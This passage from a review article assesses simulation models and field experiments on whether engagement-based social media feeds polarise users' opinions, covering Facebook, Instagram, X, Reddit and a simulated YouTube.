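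The researchers then used the fitted users to compare four feeds. One was chronological, and the other three ranked posts by the predicted chance that the user would retweet them. The first of these based its prediction on whether posts were negative, the second on popularity and the user's past retweets of the author, and the third on all three factors.

In one simulated month, the feed based on negativity showed users 26% more negative content on average than the chronological feed, but left the diversity of opinion within and between communities the same. The two feeds that used popularity and past retweets made communities more uniform and moved them further apart. The most useful predictor was how often the user had retweeted the author before, so these feeds mostly repeated each user's own habits, unlike the shared list of popular videos that brought users together in Davidson and Ye's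 model.

The paper also reports that, for some users, negative content was over 300% more common in the feed than among the posts of the accounts they followed. The feed's design hardly explains these extreme cases. Negative content was more than 3.5 times as common in the feed as among the available posts for 3.1% of users with the chronological feed, and for between 2.6% and 3.6% with the other feeds.

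A second simulation began with 25,000 users in an artificial network. After two months, accounts that posted only negative content were more than twice as common among the 1% most retweeted users as in the whole population. Even the chronological feed gave these accounts an advantage, because the simulated users were more likely to stop and read negative posts. Chavalarias and colleagues call such accounts toxic, but their classifier measured negative sentiment, which includes polite criticism as well as abuse.

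The researchers conclude that maximising engagement "necessarily" polarises opinion and overexposes users to negativity. The claim about polarisation is too strong, because their own negativity-based feed did not increase fragmentation in the month-long simulation. The claim about overexposure depends on users preferring negative posts, a preference the researchers estimated from the Twitter data.

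### From the spread of posts to polarised opinions

Some researchers fit a model to one kind of record and then check what it implies about another. Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2025), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, fitted their model to the number of users who shared each post in two Twitter debates, about Brexit in 2016 and vaccines in Italy in 2018. The Brexit data contain 19,963 chains of reposts, the longest with 256 users, and the vaccine data contain 43,923, the longest with 1,468 users.

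In the model, opinions run from −1 to 1. At each step, one user writes a new post or passes on the latest one in their feed, and a filter representing the recommender determines which followers receive it. Each follower who receives the post shifts their opinion by a fixed amount, either towards the post's opinion or away from it. The probability of moving away is half the gap between the two opinions, so attraction and repulsion are equally likely at a gap of 1. Followers may also unfollow the sender.

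Oliveira and colleagues searched for the share of new posts, the filter setting, the size of the shift and the length of the simulation that best reproduced the sizes of the real chains. The fit was close, though the model reproduced the largest chains poorly. The simulated and real cumulative distributions differed by at most about 0.4 percentage points for Brexit and 1.4 for vaccines.

Simulated opinions started evenly spread and ended in two camps. Their bimodality coefficient, which is about 0.56 for an even spread and higher for two peaks, reached 0.89 for Brexit and 0.62 for vaccines. Earlier measurements of real opinions in the vaccine data gave 0.60 to 0.67. Those opinions were not used to fit the model, so the agreement is some evidence for it, but it is a single number from one debate.

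The fitted shifts are implausibly large. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, each post that reaches a user moves their opinion by 0.19 in the Brexit model and 0.36 in the vaccine model. Three posts about vaccines can therefore move a user across the whole scale. In Keijzer and colleagues' experiment, a carefully written argument produced an estimated shift of at most about 0.04. Oliveira and colleagues note that larger shifts need fewer steps to reach a stable outcome, so the fit may be a poor guide to either the size of the shift or the number of steps separately.

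The assumed repulsion is also doubtful. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (Monti, De Francisci Morales and Bonchi, 2020) used Reddit users' activity to infer how their opinions changed over time, and found little sign of repulsion in political conversations. A model without opinions might reproduce the chains just as well, since limited attention and competition between posts alone can make a few posts spread widely while most barely spread.

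### When rival models fit the same record

In *The drivers of online polarization* (2022), Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi compared three models on the same data from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a small social network. They tried 900 combinations of parameters for their own model and measured how closely each reproduced the distribution of opinions among users and their contacts. No model fitted all four platforms well. Baumann and colleagues' model, for instance, fitted well except on Facebook, where opinions about vaccines were extremely polarised.

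For every model and platform, several quite different parameter settings fitted almost equally well. Valensise and colleagues therefore report the best 5% of settings rather than the single best one. On Reddit and Gab, the fit of their own model depended most on the assumed distribution of initial opinions, so it is little evidence of how opinions change.

This model also has a confidence bound, but the bound is meant to represent filtering by the platform's algorithm. The mathematics is the same whether users ignore distant views or the feed hides them, so a good fit cannot show which is responsible. The platform could remove the limit by changing its feed only if the feed is the cause.

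A model without a confidence bound can predict individual users' opinions. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (Vendeville, 2025) applies such a model to retweets from the 2017 French presidential campaign. Users in the model repeatedly copy the opinion of an account they retweet, choosing accounts in proportion to how often they retweet them, while official party accounts never change opinion. The model has no fitted parameters, yet the party with the highest predicted probability matched the one the user supported in 92.5% of cases.

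Most of that success comes from the retweets themselves. Among the 73% of users who had retweeted a party account directly, the model was right 96.2% of the time, but choosing the party they had retweeted most was right 95.1% of the time. The model adds more for the other 27%, where the published figures imply an accuracy of about 82%. The model correctly identified only 2% of the far-right National Front's supporters when it used mentions instead of retweets, probably because people often mention opponents to attack them.

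Vendeville's formula calculates a user's long-run probabilities as a weighted average of those of the accounts the user retweets. DeGroot's averaging rule gives the same numbers if each opinion is a set of party preferences and the party accounts never change their opinions. The 92.5% result therefore can't be used to tell whether people copy one another at random or average what they read. It also concerns which party users supported during the campaign, and a model can identify that party correctly without predicting whether anyone will change their mind.

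## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Field experiments let researchers separate a feed's effect on users' opinions from the users' own influence on what their feed contains, which records of online behaviour cannot do. The researchers choose at random which users' feeds to change, and later compare those users' opinions with those of users whose feeds were left alone. If the opinions differ by more than chance would explain, the change to the feed caused the difference.

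Some of these experiments measure opinions on policy. Most also measure how people feel about the political parties, often on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one is a common measure of affective polarisation. Models that represent each user by a single number leave this out. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (s.d.), where 0.1 s.d. is a tenth of the typical spread in people's answers.

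### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran experiments with outside academics. They recruited nearly 200,000 people through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* notes that Meta could not block the results but was closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods.

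*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Brendan Nyhan and co-authors, reports the experiment closest to lowering a feed's similarity bias. The experiment covered 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For about half of them, Facebook moved posts from friends, pages and groups on the user's own political side further down the feed.

| Source of the posts users saw | Unchanged feed | Changed feed |
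|---|---|---|
| User's own political side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| The other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The researchers measured eight political attitudes after the election, including how extreme people's ideology was, how consistently they took their side's positions and how they felt about the parties. They found no measurable effect on any of them and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant.

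This change should have made opinions less extreme if people move towards what they see, and more extreme if opposing views strongly repel them. The result is evidence against a large net effect in either direction, although attraction and repulsion could have cancelled out. Much of what moved up or down the feed was not political, since political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw.

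A second experiment replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their views on issues and their feelings about the parties did not become significantly more or less polarised.

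In Rossi and colleagues' model, when a feed no longer selects posts to attract clicks, engagement falls and users become less extreme. In the experiment, only engagement fell. But a newest-first feed is not random, and Solomon Messing points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that it showed people more political content from like-minded sources than Facebook's ranking did. The experiment may therefore have increased similarity bias for political posts instead of removing it.

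The third experiment removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds, also for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. According to a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users saw far less political news, clicked on less partisan news and knew less about current events. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, reposts make lasting splits more likely partly because they lead users to unfollow each other. That process needs many rounds of reposting and unfollowing throughout the network, so removing reposts from some people's feeds for three months barely tests it.

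### What the missing effect rules out

Some versions of the models predict an effect that the like-minded experiment would have detected. Suppose that, on the 0-to-1 scale, posts from a user's own side are at 0.8, posts from the other side at 0.2 and the rest at 0.5. The treatment then moved the average post in the feed from about 0.60 to 0.525. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly that of an even spread, the models predict these long-run differences between the two groups for users who start at 0.8:

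| Assumption about users | Predicted difference |
|---|---|
| Constant step size, no confidence bound | 0.25 s.d. |
| Friedkin-Johnsen model, susceptibility of 0.9, half the weight on the feed | 0.20 s.d. |
| Friedkin-Johnsen model, susceptibility of 0.2, half the weight on the feed | 0.03 s.d. |
| Confidence bound of 0.2 | 0 |

The experiment is evidence against high susceptibility, but it fits low susceptibility and a narrow confidence bound equally well.

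The experiment also limits how large the constant step size can be. The average user with an unchanged feed saw 267 posts a day, perhaps 18 of them political. For the effect to stay below 0.12 s.d. at the first post-election survey, six weeks in, each political post must have closed less than about 0.1% of the gap between the user's opinion and the post's. In the laboratory, people closed between a tenth and a fifth of the gap after one exposure, so those fractions cannot apply to every post in a feed. Yet even at 0.09% per post, a user who kept seeing the same stance would close 90% of the gap in about five months. The treatment shifted the average post so little that the experiment could have missed such a slow process.

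### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the paper on newest-first feeds had not accounted for this. They showed that the emergency measures reduced misinformation in the control group, which still had the ranked feed. Readers could therefore have overestimated how well Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. *Science* published the critique with an editorial and a reply from the original researchers, as Courthouse News reported.

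Later evidence supports the critics' factual claims. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, examined how many people saw each of 130,448 widely shared links between 2017 and 2022. According to a summary by Giglietto (2026), sudden changes in the relationship between sharing and viewing are further evidence of the emergency measures. Giglietto also criticises the 2020 studies for treating such measures as a fixed background.

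The critique concerns what people saw, so it does not overturn the finding that their attitudes stayed the same. But it means that for part of the study, researchers were comparing a newest-first feed with a ranked feed that Facebook had deliberately cleaned up. This is less of a problem for the like-minded experiment, because both of its groups had ranked feeds and the cleanup probably affected both.

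### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers can avoid a platform's unannounced changes by building their own platform. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. The topics were gun control and the minimum wage.

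In three of the experiments, participants got a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video just watched on the slanted system, compared with two on the balanced system. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which videos grow steadily more extreme, by assigning people to a sequence of either constant or rising extremity. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

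The slanted system changed which videos people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their policy opinions or their hostility towards the other party. The choice of first video did affect people with moderate views.

This bears on the closed loop in Rossi and colleagues' model and in Davidson and Ye's, but the loop had little time to affect opinions. Suppose a viewer starts with a video in favour of gun control and then picks at random four times. About 2.5 of the four picks will be in favour on the slanted system, compared with two on the balanced system. If the videos are at 0 and 1 on the opinion scale, the viewer's final opinion differs between the systems by an average of only 0.04 with a step size of 0.1, and 0.06 with a step size of 0.5. A viewer who always picks their own side would see only that side on either system, since both always offer at least one such video.

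The experiment is therefore good evidence that one session with a slanted recommender does not radicalise people. Liu and colleagues say it cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of vulnerable users.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed how many hostile posts people saw on X. The experiments described so far changed which political side the posts came from or how posts were selected. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. *Science* published the paper in 2025 under a different title.

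The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. After three days without changes, the extension altered treated users' feeds for seven days in the summer of 2024.

- Among 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down for some, who then saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. They rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06).
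- Among the other 529, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics, and exposure rose by 23%. These users rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

Both intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than estimated. A chance result is less likely because the two treatments worked in opposite directions. Only about a quarter of participants noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

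This experiment measured hostility, not opinions on policy, so it cannot test predictions about where opinions settle. Like Keijzer and colleagues' experiment with moral vocabulary, it suggests that a post's stance is not all that matters.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found an effect on opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

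| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 s.d. | +0.02 s.d. |
| Party identification and affective polarisation | 0.00 s.d. | 0.00 s.d. |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 s.d. | −0.06 s.d. |
| Conservative share of followed accounts | +0.17 s.d. | +0.01 s.d. |

Only the three largest effects are statistically significant, and all of them come from switching the algorithm on. The views concerned policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

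The algorithm showed more conservative content than the chronological feed, 17.1% of posts compared with 14.6%, and far fewer posts from news organisations. Users who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of users who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they had less reason to change their opinions back.

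This pattern resembles the models of follow suggestions, in which a recommender changes the network and the network then preserves the effect. It may also explain the null results on Facebook, where researchers altered the feeds of people who had already chosen their friends and pages under the algorithm's influence. However, the experiment did not randomise which feed people were using beforehand. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for some other reason, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

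The opinion shift looks more like Lanzetti and colleagues' simulations, where a population moves towards whatever content is available, than evidence that personalisation drives people apart. Gauthier and colleagues report no effect on polarisation, by which they mean hostility between the parties rather than the spread of opinions. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm widened the gap between the parties' supporters on these issues without making them dislike each other more, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison.

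### Six months on three platforms

The longest experiment covers Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the feeds of Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. Of 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their usual feeds and the rest got one of five alternatives:

- The first moved up posts and comments that expressed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
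- The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

Together, the five feeds reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 s.d. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. When the feeds were analysed separately, only the second and fifth had significant effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 s.d. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in empathy for the other side or in support for political violence.

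The fourth feed is the most similar to the neutral videos in Davidson and Ye's simulations, which brought opinions together because people on both sides liked them. The feed was estimated to reduce hostility, but the effect was not statistically significant, and the result tests the simulations' prediction about opinions only indirectly.

The engagement results are more relevant to the trade-off in Rossi and colleagues' model between getting more clicks and shifting opinions less. The alternative feeds reduced hostility. They also lowered active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised active time by 0.32 minutes a day on X. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing its users' attention, but these results don't show whether it could also avoid shifting their opinions.

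The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. The last survey received 3,739 responses, compared with 16,823 at sign-up, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. That probably made the measured effect smaller than it would have been if their phone feeds had changed too.

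### Changing one feed or everyone's

In all the experiments on real platforms, participants were a tiny part of the population. Their friends, the accounts they followed and the people writing the posts carried on as before. A policy applies to everyone, and some models predict that changing everyone's feed would have very different effects from changing a few people's.

Davidson and Ye's model is one of them. With their settings and the simplified calculation given earlier, raising the weight on popularity from 0.5 to 0.6 for everyone gives a single video about 82% of the feed. If the platform raised that weight for only one user in a thousand, everybody else's likes would still be spread over seven equally popular videos, so the treated users would see much the same mix as before. An experiment would show no effect, even though the same change for all users would concentrate the feed on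 one video.

Other models predict almost no difference between changing some users' feeds and changing everyone's. In the Friedkin-Johnsen calculation for the like-minded experiment, posts stayed at 0.2 and 0.8 because the feeds of the people writing them had not changed. If everyone got the new feed and each camp's posts followed its members' opinions, the effect would grow by only about 7% at a susceptibility of 0.9 and 1% at 0.2. The new feed contains nearly as many posts from the other side as from the user's own, so shifts in the two camps' posts mostly cancel out. The unchanged feeds of the rest of the population can therefore explain a model's mismatch with the experimental results only if the model contains a feedback loop, such as virality, unfollowing or mutual reinforcement.

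The incentives of people who post could be such a process. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that the 2020 experiments do not address the main criticism of ranking by engagement, that it rewards people for producing divisive content. Politicians don't change their style because a few thousand users see a different feed. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than theirs because it would change these incentives and because less hostile users would share posts that are less hostile, but their design could not measure either.

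In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, takes the effects of the 2020 experiments on affective polarisation to be below 0.03 s.d. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times as large, after allowing for years of use, other people's exposure and the fact that Facebook had already cut partisan content. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by 1.1 s.d. over 40 years. Cunningham concludes that the experiments are consistent with social media having caused all of that growth, but his own multiplier gives at most 0.6 s.d., or about half.

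### When a null result should count against a model

A modeller can explain away almost any null result by saying that the experiment was too short or changed too few feeds. If a model predicts a large effect only after years, and only when everyone's feed changes, no ordinary experiment can contradict it. The modeller can also choose a smaller step size or a narrower confidence bound after each null result. Platforms could make such predictions easier to test by changing the feeds of whole groups of connected users and comparing them with other groups, but none of these experiments did so.

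Evidence from outside the platforms gives some reason to doubt that social media has a large effect on polarisation. Cunningham himself thinks it probably does not account for most of the growth in American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content, and other countries with social media have not seen a similar rise in hostility between parties. Social media could still have made a smaller contribution.

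The positive results are also a problem for the long-horizon defence, because they appeared quickly. X's algorithm changed opinions in seven weeks, and a feed with fewer hostile posts changed feelings about the other party in seven days. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues change faster than party loyalty, which may need much longer than a few weeks. If so, opinions on issues, which the models describe, should be among the first things to respond to a feed.

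Political attitudes changed when X's algorithm altered the political slant of people's feeds and whom they followed. Attitudes did not measurably change when Facebook cut the share of posts from a user's own side by a third, although that share is decisive in models of similarity bias. The experiments differ in platform, year and participants, so this comparison is not conclusive. But it suggests that some models may be wrong about which feature of a feed matters, and running an experiment for longer would not correct that error.
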